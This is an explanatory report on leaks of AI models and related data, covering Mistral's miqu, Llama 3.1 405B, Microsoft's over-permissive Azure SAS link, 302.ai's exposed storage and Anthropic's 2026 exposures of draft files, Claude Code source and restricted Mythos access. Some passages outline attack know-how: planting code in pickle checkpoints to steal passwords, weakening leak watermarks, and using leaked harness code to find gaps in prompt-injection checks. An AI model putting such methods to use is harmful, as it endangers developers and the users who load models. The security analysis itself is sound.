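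One person in the attribution thread asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Someone replied that Mistral had already shared a quantised version with its partners, which fits Mensch's statement. Even if the leaker had done the rounding, a mark of this kind could survive. If rounding changed each weight by a random amount about ten times as large as ε, the errors over a million weights would mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 10,000ε (10ε multiplied by the square root of a million). The right customer's total would be about a hundred times larger.

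Marks in a model's outputs can help the developer identify a leaked copy when it can't inspect the weights, for example because someone is running the copy behind a website. The developer can train each customer's copy to give an odd reply to a different secret phrase, then type the phrases into the website and see which one works. The developer can also train a copy to slightly favour words from a secret list. If the list covers half of the words in ordinary text, a normal model would use about 500 listed words per 1,000, give or take 16, so a marked copy that used 600 would stand out.

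Models also have unintended quirks. In EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, a researcher gave several of OpenAI's GPT-3 models strange tokens that made them behave erratically. The behaviour of models fine-tuned to follow instructions correlated with that of the models they came from, so the researcher could match them up. A similar test might have linked miqu to another Mistral model more reliably than its writing style did. It could not have identified the leaker, because every customer's copy of the same model would have the same quirks.

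A mark does not stop anyone from copying or running the model. It can discourage a leak only if recipients know about it and expect consequences. It also identifies only the copy, so a customer with fifty employees with access to the files would still have to work out which of them posted it. Someone who suspects a mark can try to weaken it by training the model further, and two recipients can look for it by comparing their copies.

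It is unclear whether Mistral's watermark identified anyone. Within about three days of the upload, Mensch knew that the leak had come from a customer's employee. He could have learned this from a watermark specific to that customer, but the customer or the employee might also have admitted it. Mistral might have put the same watermark in every copy, which would prove that the model was Mistral's without showing who had leaked it. Mensch did not name the customer or say that the watermark had identified it.

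### Llama 3.1 405B appears a day early

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Earlier that day, the GenAI360 newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that almost 820 gigabytes had leaked from a Hugging Face repository and that the model was on 4chan. The newsletter put the word "accidentally" in quotation marks but did not explain why.

NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, dated the first report to early that morning. If that was Chinese time, as seems likely, it was still 22 July in the United States. NewBeeNLP gave the size as 763.84 gigabytes, and the two figures agree if it was counting in binary units, since 763.84 GiB is 820.2 GB. That is slightly more than the 810 GB of the whole model at full precision, so the leak was too small to contain both the raw version and the one fine-tuned to follow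 instructions. Neither account makes clear which one leaked.

The suggestion that a visibility setting caused the leak comes mainly from NewBeeNLP, which wrote that the repository's owner had "apparently" failed to make it private in time. This is plausible, because a company preparing a release has to upload the files before the announcement, and if the repository is public by mistake, anyone who finds it can download them. But NewBeeNLP did not name the owner, who could have been someone at Meta, someone at a partner company with early access, or someone who had no right to the files and uploaded them deliberately. In the last case, the public setting would not have been a mistake, and the leak would be much more like miqu.

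Test scores for Llama 3.1 405B leaked separately from its weights, and the two leaks are easy to confuse. Neowin's *Leaked benchmarks suggest Meta Llama 3.1 405B model may outperform OpenAI's GPT-4o* (2024) described scores posted on a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. The scores suggested that the model might beat GPT-4o on several tests, though not on writing code. Longport, a financial news service, traced "the leak" to a Microsoft page on GitHub, but it probably meant the scores, which it went on to discuss. These accounts don't show that the weights came from Microsoft.

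Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the leaked files with the official ones, as an engineer did for LLaMA. It is also unknown how many people finished downloading the 405B model before its release.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025

Something similar may have happened to OpenAI a year later, though there is no good evidence that any weights leaked. Repositories named gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b appeared online and then disappeared shortly before the company released the models on 5 August 2025. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* reported that the accounts involved included some belonging to OpenAI staff. A repository may not contain a usable model, so a screenshot of its name shows only that someone was preparing a release.

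Some technical details of gpt-oss-120b did leak, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) used them in one of its examples to demonstrate the model. A user tells the model that details about it have leaked in the last couple of days and asks how many "experts" it has per layer. (Experts are blocks of the network, and the model uses only a few at a time.) The model searches the web and correctly answers 128.

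The announcement also shows how many outsiders can be involved in a release. OpenAI worked with 14 named hosting and software platforms before the launch, and also with four chip companies. They may not all have received the weights early, but partners need something to test if a model is to run properly on the first day. A developer may therefore be giving more people access just when it most wants to keep the release quiet.

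### Why neither leak did much harm

Miqu gave people a good model that they could run privately, but they already had others. Anyone could download Mixtral, and Mistral had built miqu from Llama 2, which had been available for six months. Stronger hosted models arrived soon afterwards. On 8 March, *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) listed four new models from four companies that tested near or above GPT-4. People who wanted to remove a model's safeguards still needed its weights, but for most other purposes miqu's advantage did not last long.

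Mistral may have lost some business to the leak, since hobbyists who could run miqu at home had less reason to pay for Mistral Medium. Companies would have been more cautious about building products on weights they had no permission to use. As with LLaMA, nobody has publicly traced serious misuse to the leaked copy.

The Llama 3.1 405B leak mostly gave people access to the model about a day before its official release. Meta's official download page, *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024), required users to accept a licence and share their contact details, which is not much of an obstacle to someone with bad intentions. Few people could have done much with the model during that day, because most lacked the hardware to run it at full precision and would have needed time to make smaller versions.

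An early leak takes away the developer's chance to cancel or delay the release. After uploading the files to a repository for the launch, a company might discover a dangerous ability in its final tests, or a government might ask it to wait. If the repository is private, the company can delete it. Meta went ahead with its release, so losing that option for a day made no practical difference.

If Meta had intended to keep the 405B model private, the leak would have given away one of the most capable models in the world. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, an entry in a database of AI models, ranks it second of the 67 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release. By June 2026 it had fallen to 169th of 248, and OpenRouter's *Meta* listing shows that no provider on that marketplace has served the raw version since April.

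## Microsoft's 38 terabytes, 2020 to 2023: one storage link with too much access

Between July 2020 and June 2023, a download link on a public web page gave anyone who used it access to 38 terabytes of Microsoft's private files. The company's AI researchers had posted the link to share image-recognition models. Wiz, a cloud security company, found it while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. Wiz published its account, *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, on 18 September 2023, and Microsoft (2023) published a shorter post the same day.

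LLaMA and miqu leaked because someone with access passed on a model that its owner wanted to restrict. In this case, Microsoft wanted everyone to have the models but accidentally exposed other files in the same storage.

### The models Microsoft meant to publish

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that name the object in a picture. Some of the models were "adversarially robust", meaning that tiny changes to the pixels rarely made them give the wrong name. To train such a model, researchers look for the small change to each picture that most increases the model's error, then adjust the weights to reduce that error.

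This made the models less accurate at their original task, but people could adapt them more successfully to new tasks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the best robust model reached 95.5% accuracy with only a simple final layer retrained, compared with 81.3% for the best ordinary model.

The researchers, who worked at Microsoft and MIT, put their code and models in a GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer. Microsoft also said in a blog post, *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, that all the models were available for download. The files are small. One of them, Hugging Face's *robust-imagenet-models / resnet18_l2_eps0.05.ckpt*, is 93.6 megabytes, about 1/1,400 the size of the largest LLaMA checkpoint.

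Downloads of these models did Microsoft no harm. Neither company reported any valuable private weights among the other files, though neither published a full list of what the storage held.

### How a SAS token works

Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, keep files in storage accounts, which are divided into containers that work much like folders. Each account has a secret key that opens everything in it. A shared access signature (SAS) token lets someone who has the key share files without handing over the key. The token is a string of text at the end of a web address, so anyone with the address can use it.

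According to Wiz, the researchers used an account SAS, the broadest of Azure's several types of token. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* explains how to make one.

The user first chooses the scope: which storage services the link covers, and whether it works on the account as a whole, on containers, on individual files, or on all of these. The user then chooses the permissions, each represented by one letter. In Microsoft's sample link, `sp=rwlc` lets the holder read, write, list and create files. The user must also set an expiry time, but Azure puts no upper limit on it. The user can also add a start time or restrict the link to certain IP addresses.

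The user's own computer then signs these choices. It joins the settings into one piece of text and combines them with the account key, using a standard function called HMAC-SHA256:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key, settings)

The resulting signature is a 256-bit number that nobody can feasibly work out without the key. The finished link contains the settings in plain text and the signature. When somebody opens the link, Azure recalculates the signature from the settings with its own copy of the key and checks that the two signatures match. Changing even one letter of the settings completely changes the correct signature, so a reader can't make a read-only link writable by adding a "w" to the settings.

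Azure can check any link this way without keeping a list of the links people have made, so administrators have no list to look at. The web browser does the signing, and Azure has no record that a new token exists. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Microsoft's guidance that "it's not possible to audit the generation of SAS tokens". Administrators can turn on logging to see which tokens people are using, but they have to do so for each storage account separately and pay for it. A token that nobody has used won't appear in the logs.

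Cancelling a token is awkward for the same reason. Azure accepts any unexpired link with a valid signature, so the only way to stop an account SAS early is to replace the key that signed it. This also breaks every other link signed with that key, including those that customers or colleagues depend on. Microsoft's training page *Manage access with stored access policies* calls this "a critical weakness" of SAS tokens. Its remedy is to keep a link's settings in a policy on Azure's servers, so that deleting the policy disables the link. But this works only for a narrower type of token, the service SAS, and not for an account SAS.

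### How the researchers set the link

| Setting | What readers needed | What the link allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The folder of published models | The whole storage account |
| Permissions | Reading | Full control, including overwriting and deleting |
| Expiry | Long enough for people to use the models | Until 6 October 2051 |

The link's scope did the most damage. That mistake began with the choice of an account SAS token, though Wiz described it as a wrong setting. An account SAS specifies the storage account but not a folder or file, so the researchers would have needed a service SAS to limit the link to one folder. They could have made the account SAS less dangerous by allowing it to read individual files but not list them, so that a stranger would have had to guess the names of the private files.

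A public download link did not need to grant full control, and Microsoft has not said why this one did. Whoever made the token may have selected every permission to avoid trouble later, or may have made it for the team's own use and then pasted it into the instructions.

The 2051 expiry date was the most defensible of the three choices, although it drew a lot of attention for being so far off. People keep using published research models for years, and a thirty-year link would have been harmless if it had been read-only and limited to a folder of public files. Microsoft now recommends that SAS links last an hour or less. A link in public instructions has to last longer than that, so following this advice would have meant sharing the models some other way.

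Azure already let customers make a container public, so that anyone could read its files without a token, according to Microsoft's *Authorize requests to Azure Storage*. The researchers could have put the models in a public container in a separate account, which would have kept everything else private. Wiz recommends a separate account for anything a company shares with outsiders.

The storage account's name may help explain why the public and private files were together. The name, "robustnessws" followed by ten digits, looks like one that Azure's machine-learning service generated for a workspace. Trend Micro's *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service* explains that each such workspace has an associated storage account for its notebooks, logs, datasets and models. If this was one of those accounts, the researchers may have left everything where the service put it, without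 ever deciding to keep public and private files together.

### From the first link to the last

| Date | Event | Days since the link first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | A researcher adds the link to GitHub | 0 |
| 5 October 2021 | The first token expires | 442 |
| 6 October 2021 | Someone extends the expiry to 2051 | 443 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it | 1,067 |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft revokes the token | 1,069 |
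| 7 July 2023 | Microsoft replaces the link on GitHub | 1,082 |
| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft finishes its investigation | 1,122 |
| 18 September 2023 | Both companies publish | 1,155 |

The original token expired after less than 15 months, and the download stopped working. Nobody can edit the expiry date of an account SAS because it is part of what the key signs, so someone must have made a new token and gone through the scope and permissions again. This was the team's best opportunity to notice the problem. Instead, they made the link last for another thirty years, perhaps to avoid ever having to fix it again.

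Wiz's timeline does not list the first token's permissions separately, but Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, said in TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data* that the overly permissive token had been public for three years. If only the second token was too broad, the exposure lasted 626 days rather than 1,069.

On the day Microsoft replaced the link, Hadi Salman, the paper's first author, uploaded the models to Hugging Face, where anyone can still download them from Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023). A user, BenjoCowley, later reported in *Link to code is broken* that the link to the original repository no longer worked.

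### The missed scanner alert

Microsoft has a system that rescans the complete history of every public repository belonging to the company or its affiliates, looking for passwords, keys and tokens published by mistake. Microsoft acknowledged that the system had detected this link, but that the finding was "incorrectly marked as a false positive".

Microsoft said that it had fixed the underlying cause, but did not explain what the cause was, whether a person or a program had dismissed the alert, or when the alert came. The date matters because a correct response in 2020 would have prevented nearly the whole exposure, while one in June 2023 would have made little difference.

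A person might understandably have made this mistake. Most secrets in public code are obviously out of place, but the researchers had put this link in their download instructions on purpose. Someone who checked only whether the team had meant to publish the link, and not what else it gave access to, would have closed the alert.

That check would not have been hard to automate, because a SAS link contains its settings in plain text. A program can read the permission letters and the expiry year without accessing the storage. GitHub was also scanning public code with a SAS detector that Microsoft had supplied, which flagged links to sensitive content such as disk images and private keys. A detector like that could miss a link to harmless models even when the same token also gave access to a disk image in another folder. Microsoft has since extended the detector to flag any SAS token that grants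 excessive permissions or lasts too long.

### What the link exposed

The private files included backups of two employees' workstations. Both employees had left the company by the time Microsoft described the incident. In the backups, Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys, and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees on Microsoft Teams, the company's chat program. The backups therefore exposed many people who had nothing to do with the models.

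Wiz told The Stack that it had scanned only a small part of the data. It found credentials for Git, Azure, Docker and Slack, private keys for encryption and for logging in to other machines, and keys to Azure storage accounts. Anyone with a working account key could have made new SAS tokens for that account, and its administrators would have had no list of them. Replacing the key behind the GitHub link would have disabled those tokens only if they had been made with the same key.

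Microsoft's description was much milder. It said the exposed information was unique to the two former employees and their workstations, and that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The claim about internal services could be true if the passwords and keys had stopped working. At least some of them probably had, since companies normally close the accounts of people who leave. But Microsoft did not say it had tested them, and until someone does, exposed passwords to internal services are a risk to those services.

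It is also unclear what took up so much space. Two workstations would need 19 terabytes each to fill 38, which is a lot for ordinary office computers, although repeated backups of the same disks add up. Research data may have made up much of the total. The size is a poor guide to the harm, because a leaked password of a few bytes can do more damage than terabytes of training pictures.

When TechTarget asked whether anyone besides Wiz had taken the data, a Microsoft spokesperson replied, "Our investigation did not identify any other unintended access." This is reassuring only if the investigators had good records, which Microsoft did not describe. Azure keeps its standard storage metrics for up to 93 days, less than a tenth of the time the link was public. Detailed logs go back further only if someone has turned them on. The investigators also had to distinguish intruders from ordinary readers,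 who used the same token.

Tamari said that "practically anyone" could have found and exploited the link. Copying all 38 terabytes would have taken about three and a half days on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and copying the passwords would have taken moments. TechTarget noted a warning from Orca, another security company, that attackers can discover exposed cloud storage within minutes. This link was a little better hidden than most, because the account looked private from the outside and an attacker had to find the GitHub page and then think to check whether the link opened anything else. But over three years, someone may well have tried it.

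### How an outsider could have altered the models

Because the link gave write access, an attacker could have replaced the public models with altered ones. The repository had instructions for downloading a model file and loading it with a script. If an attacker had overwritten that file, anyone following those instructions on Microsoft's genuine page would have downloaded the altered version.

Many model files can run code when opened, because they use pickle, the Python programming language's standard way of saving data. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer that opens the file. An attacker could have taken a genuine model and added an instruction to send the user's passwords to a remote server. The model would still have recognised pictures as well as before, because its weights would not have changed.

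Wiz was right in its warning but named the wrong software. The researchers had built their models with PyTorch, a library that uses pickle to save checkpoints. Wiz described the files as "ckpt", which it said was a format that another library, TensorFlow, produces using pickle. TensorFlow's own checkpoints do not use pickle, and ".ckpt" is just a common ending for the names of checkpoint files.

In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch's developers called loading pickle files "inherently unsafe" and announced that version 2.6 would by default use a restricted mode meant only for weights. Until then, the ordinary loading command ran whatever instructions it found in the file. The developers also mentioned an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who had attacked the company's training of large models partly by planting malicious code in checkpoints.

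The restricted mode is safer but has also had problems. One flaw, listed in OSV's database of software vulnerabilities as *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), let a malicious checkpoint corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code even with the restriction on. Version 2.10.0 fixed it.

This kind of attack could have spread well beyond Microsoft. Malicious code in a checkpoint runs with the access of whoever loads it, and people who download research models often work at universities and companies that have their own models. An attacker who altered a harmless public classifier might have stolen private weights from another organisation that had made no mistake with its own storage.

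Nobody has reported that this happened. In its post, Microsoft does not discuss the possibility or say whether it compared the stored models with the originals. Readers could have made that comparison if the researchers had published a cryptographic hash of each file on GitHub. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. Hugging Face displays one for each of the re-uploaded models. An attacker with write access to the storage could not have changed a hash on GitHub unless the Git credentials in the backups still worked.

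### Whether to blame the token or the people who used it

Wiz said the root cause was sharing files through account SAS tokens, which it considers unsafe for giving files to outsiders because they are hard to track and can last practically forever. Microsoft replied that there was "no security issue or vulnerability" in Azure Storage or the SAS feature. In its view, a researcher had mishandled a secret.

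They disagree less than it seems. A vulnerability usually means a system lets someone do what its rules forbid, but Azure allowed only what the link's settings permitted. Wiz objected that the rules made a serious mistake easy to make and very hard for anyone else to see.

Microsoft's own documents support much of that complaint. Microsoft acknowledges in its guidance that nobody can audit the creation of tokens, and its training page describes the trouble with revoking them. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* recommends a different type, the user delegation SAS, which depends on the creator's identity instead of the account key. According to Wiz, it lasts at most seven days. That type dates from 2018, so it was available when the researchers made their link, though they would have had to renew it every week.

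Parts of Microsoft's reply also don't apply to this case. In its post, Microsoft pointed out that customers can revoke SAS tokens for one container without changing the account key, and advised them to attach tokens to a stored policy for this purpose. This link used an account SAS, which doesn't support stored policies, so neither point would have helped.

Other incidents suggest that the researchers were not unusually careless. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes how SAS tokens with too many permissions could have let attackers replace the downloads of Microsoft's PC Manager. Attackers can also exploit the lack of records. TechRepublic's *White Hat Hackers Discover Microsoft Leak of 38TB of Internal Data* reports that Microsoft's security staff warned on 7 September 2023, eleven days before the disclosure, that intruders may create powerful, long-lasting SAS tokens to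 keep their access.

Still, the token's design explains only part of what happened. Workstation backups were stored in the same account as public downloads, and the link stayed public even though Microsoft's scanner had found it. Administrators could not list the tokens, but Wiz notes that they could have disabled SAS access for the account or stopped staff from reading the account key, which is needed to sign an account SAS.

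Both companies had commercial interests, since Wiz's report promotes its own product for finding such tokens and Microsoft needed customers to trust Azure. Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026), about a different flaw in Microsoft's cloud, notes that Wiz now belongs to Alphabet. This is a more obvious conflict of interest, because Alphabet's Google Cloud competes with Azure. But these interests give little reason to doubt Wiz's technical description of SAS tokens, which agrees with Microsoft's documentation.

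Wiz makes the stronger argument about prevention. Its co-founder Ami Luttwak said in The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations* that such cases are getting harder to monitor as more teams handle huge amounts of data and share it with colleagues or the public. Even if a company tells its hundreds of researchers to handle tokens carefully and most of them do, one who picks the wrong settings can expose data, and with an account SAS nobody else is likely to notice.

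### 302.ai, October 2026

A more recent exposure in Azure storage affected 302.ai, a company that gives customers access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of its files, 22.72 terabytes in all, in publicly accessible storage, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). (The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gives a slightly higher number.)

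Nearly 9 terabytes were images, and most of the rest was video and audio. The data also included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with people's home addresses and dates of birth. Several of the logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. Some of the documents were about research on developing language models, but Tech Times UK does not mention any model weights.

302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had downloaded them. It thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not establish how it had happened. How long the exposure lasted is not publicly known.

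302.ai most likely set its storage container to public, which is a simpler mistake than Microsoft's. Microsoft's account was private, and outsiders got in through a link that wasn't on any list its administrators had. Anyone can read the files in a public container without a token, but they can't alter them, and an administrator can find the problem by looking at the container's settings. An overly broad SAS token could also have left 302.ai's storage open, in which case the company may have had as much trouble seeing the problem as Microsoft did.

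## Anthropic's exposures of March and April 2026: draft files, source code and a restricted model

Within about two weeks in spring 2026, people outside Anthropic gained access to three things the company had meant to keep private. In late March, anyone could read thousands of its unpublished website files, including a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. On 7 April, a small group reportedly began using Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because the model was so good at hacking. None of these incidents is known to have exposed model weights.

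### The draft files

Anthropic keeps the text and images for its website in a database called a content management system. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that every file in this database was public unless someone set it to private. Anyone who knew how to query the database could read files without logging in, including files that had never appeared on the website.

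Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review the material. Pauwels found close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were leftover banners, logos and pictures from old blog posts. More sensitive files included details of an invitation-only retreat in Britain for the heads of large European companies, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

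The draft about Mythos attracted the most attention. It described Mythos as the most capable model Anthropic had trained and as posing unprecedented cybersecurity risks. It also used the name Capybara for a new class of model, larger and more expensive than Opus, then the company's top range. When Fortune asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers and called the model a "step change". The company announced Mythos Preview 12 days later, so the leak mostly revealed the model early.

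Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its own AI tools had played no part. It did not explain the error further, but iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, written by a developer, gives a likely explanation. The database was a commercial product called Sanity, which by default lets anyone read anything a customer has marked as published. Some websites need this because the visitor's browser fetches the content directly. Anthropic's site assembles its pages on a server instead, so the company could have switched off public access without breaking the site.

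The developer thinks someone marked the Mythos announcement as published in the database before there was a web page to display it. A person browsing the site would have seen no change. This is a guess, but it would explain how a draft became readable under Sanity's normal rules. The document dated from 13 March, so it may have been open for 13 days.

Anthropic's first fix was apparently to delete the draft announcement, but Sanity keeps old versions of documents (for a year by default on business accounts), and the public could read those too. The developer retrieved the deleted draft and emailed Anthropic at 10pm on 26 March. Anthropic replied nine minutes later, and by the next morning it required a login for all access.

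This problem was easier to fix than Microsoft's storage link, because one setting controlled access and an administrator could see it. It may also have been easier for outsiders to find. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can now search public systems for files like these and spot patterns in their names. The developer at iter.ca similarly asked Claude to send test requests to Anthropic's database.

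### How a source map gets into a package

Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on a server. This kind of software, often called a harness, gives the model instructions, lets it edit files and run commands, and limits what it may do. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry that programmers use to install packages.

Anthropic's programmers write the harness in a language called TypeScript, with comments and descriptive names. Before a release, a program called a bundler combines the files, removes the comments and shortens the names, so a function called `checkPermission` might become `a`. The result runs just as well but is hard for people to read.

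That makes errors hard to trace, because when the released program crashes, the error message gives a position in the scrambled code rather than the original. The bundler can therefore also produce a source map, a file that matches each position to the original line. Many source maps also contain the complete original code, so anyone who has one of these maps can read that code.

Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, a tool it owns. According to AkitaOnRails (2026), a programmer's blog, Bun produces source maps by default. Some people initially blamed a known bug in Bun, but its creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affected a part of Bun that Claude Code doesn't use. The simpler explanation is that Bun produced the source map as usual and nobody excluded it from the package.

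InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* lists three ordinary ways to do that:

- Add `*.map` to `.npmignore`, a list of files to leave out.
- Use the `files` setting in `package.json` to list what may go in.
- Run `npm pack --dry-run`, which shows what the package would contain without publishing it.

A list of permitted files is usually safer than a list of forbidden ones. If a programmer forgets to permit a necessary file, the program won't work, so they will probably find out quickly. Forgetting to forbid a source map doesn't break the program, so they may not notice. The permitted list can still be too broad if, for example, it includes a whole folder. The dry run helps only if someone reads the output, so a company could also have its release software reject any package that contains a `.map` file.

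### The Claude Code leak of 31 March

Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a 59.8-megabyte source map that revealed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, according to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026). Trend Micro blames the `.npmignore` file, which did not exclude source maps.

Accounts differ on where the readable code was. Trend Micro reports that the map contained it, while InfoQ reports that the map pointed to a ZIP archive in Anthropic's cloud storage, which anyone could download. Both may be right, since the map was large enough to contain the code, with more than 100 bytes for every line. If the archive was public, Anthropic had made a second mistake, because leaving the map out of the package would have hidden the archive's address but would not have stopped outsiders from downloading it.

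Anthropic had made a similar mistake before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, and that Anthropic then withdrew it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) called the March leak the second in just over a year. InfoQ mentions earlier versions in 2025 that contained full source maps, and reports that March 2026 may have been the third such error. The sources agree that Anthropic repeated the error but differ on how many times it occurred.

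Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If that is correct, the normal safeguards let a source map through 13 months after the first leak. Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and promised measures to prevent another.

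### Copies, takedowns and malware

Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, found the source map and posted about it on X, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic withdrew the package within hours. WeAreDevelopers (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that people had forked the code more than 41,000 times by then. A GitHub user can make a fork, or copy, with one click, so this figure overstates how many people studied the code, but it is still far more copies than any company could track down.

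Anthropic sent GitHub copyright notices, as Meta had done over the LLaMA download script. The notices temporarily blocked about 8,100 repositories, some of which were legitimate, according to IANS Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026). Meta's complaint had affected 403 repositories. Anthropic said it had not meant to take down so many and reversed most of the removals. The code was already circulating elsewhere.

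Trend Micro found that within 24 hours criminals had set up GitHub pages that claimed to offer the leaked code. Some of the pages appeared near the top of Google's results. The downloads contained Vidar, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords created within a week of the leak and confirmed that two distributed malware. The same group had probably been running similar scams since February, using the names of more than 25 other products, so it might have tricked some of these victims with a different lure even without the leak. The criminals needed only the publicity around the leak, not Anthropic's code.

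On the same day as the leak, someone published malicious versions of axios, a package that Claude Code depends on. This attack was unrelated to the leak and more serious. The malicious versions stayed on npm for about three hours, and InfoQ warned that people who installed or updated Claude Code during that time might have received one. The leaked source map only revealed code and did not change what the program does, but a customer with an infected computer could easily have blamed it.

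### What the code gave away

Anthropic said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Any working password left in the code would have been available to everyone who downloaded the package. The code did reveal unreleased features, including a virtual pet for users and a way for Claude Code to keep working in the background.

The leaked source code also revealed a defence against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. According to Trend Micro, Claude Code could add fake tool descriptions to its traffic, which would contaminate the data a rival collected. A rival that knows what the fakes look like can try to filter them out. Another feature, "Undercover Mode", gave Claude instructions not to reveal internal names when Anthropic's staff used it to contribute to public projects.

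Some programmers thought the reaction was excessive. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that customers already had all the code in scrambled form, and that the instructions to the model were readable text inside the program. A determined competitor could have worked out a lot from this material. But the original names and comments make the code much easier to understand, and they can show why Anthropic's programmers made a particular choice.

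The leak may also have helped attackers. A common attack on tools like Claude Code is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file for the model to read and follow. Someone who knows where the harness checks for such instructions can look for gaps in those checks. Paz was more worried that the code showed how Claude Code connects to Anthropic's internal systems.

These are reasonable concerns, though much of the information will lose its value as Anthropic changes the software. A person could copy the leaked harness and connect it to another company's model, but would still need Anthropic's servers to use Claude.

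### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in tests, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working attacks. Anthropic therefore did not release the model to the public. The company gave access through its Project Glasswing programme to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

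Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg's source described.

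| | Anthropic | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | Was investigating a report of it | Had happened regularly since 7 April |
| Route | The report concerned a vendor's environment | A contractor's access, plus a guess at the model's online address |
| Purpose | Did not say | Curiosity, not cyberattacks |
| Wider effects | No evidence of any beyond the vendor | The group may have reached other Anthropic models |

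The screenshots and demonstration are good evidence that the group had access. What they did with it is less certain, since the main evidence that they did not use it for hacking is one anonymous person's word. Anthropic's account also became more definite as other outlets repeated it. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reported that no Anthropic systems were affected, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported only that the company had seen no indication that they were. The weaker claim is easier to believe a day after the news broke.

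According to SiliconANGLE, the contractor worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group found Mythos partly with information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a supplier of AI training data. If so, the contractor had a good reason to have a login but apparently no permission to use this model. Under the rule of least privilege, the system should have checked whether the account was allowed to use Mythos, even if the user knew the model's hard-to-guess address.

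The incident was therefore partly misuse by an insider and partly, it seems, an operational lapse. It is less clear whose lapse it was, because Anthropic chose to rely on the vendor's systems but did not run them. The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. This is a good argument, and much the same as the one about LLaMA's recipients, although access in this case reportedly came through a contractor who tested models, not an employee of a Glasswing partner.

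Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model if a random Discord group could get in. That doesn't follow, because the group had help from someone with a login, and a government might or might not have found similar help. But a government that did get in would have had no reason to show a journalist.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, April) reported that the full extent of the access was unclear. Neither the vendor nor the contractor has been publicly named. It is unclear when the group lost access, but Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that, according to Bloomberg, the group still had it.

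### Using a model without having its weights

The group had access to Mythos but not a copy of it, though the headline on that article, which said they had "leaked" the model, could suggest otherwise. When someone queries a hosted model, the weights stay on the server and only the answer comes back. A group that used Mythos for two weeks would have had the answers from that period but no file from which to run the model afterwards.

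| | Access to a hosted model | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
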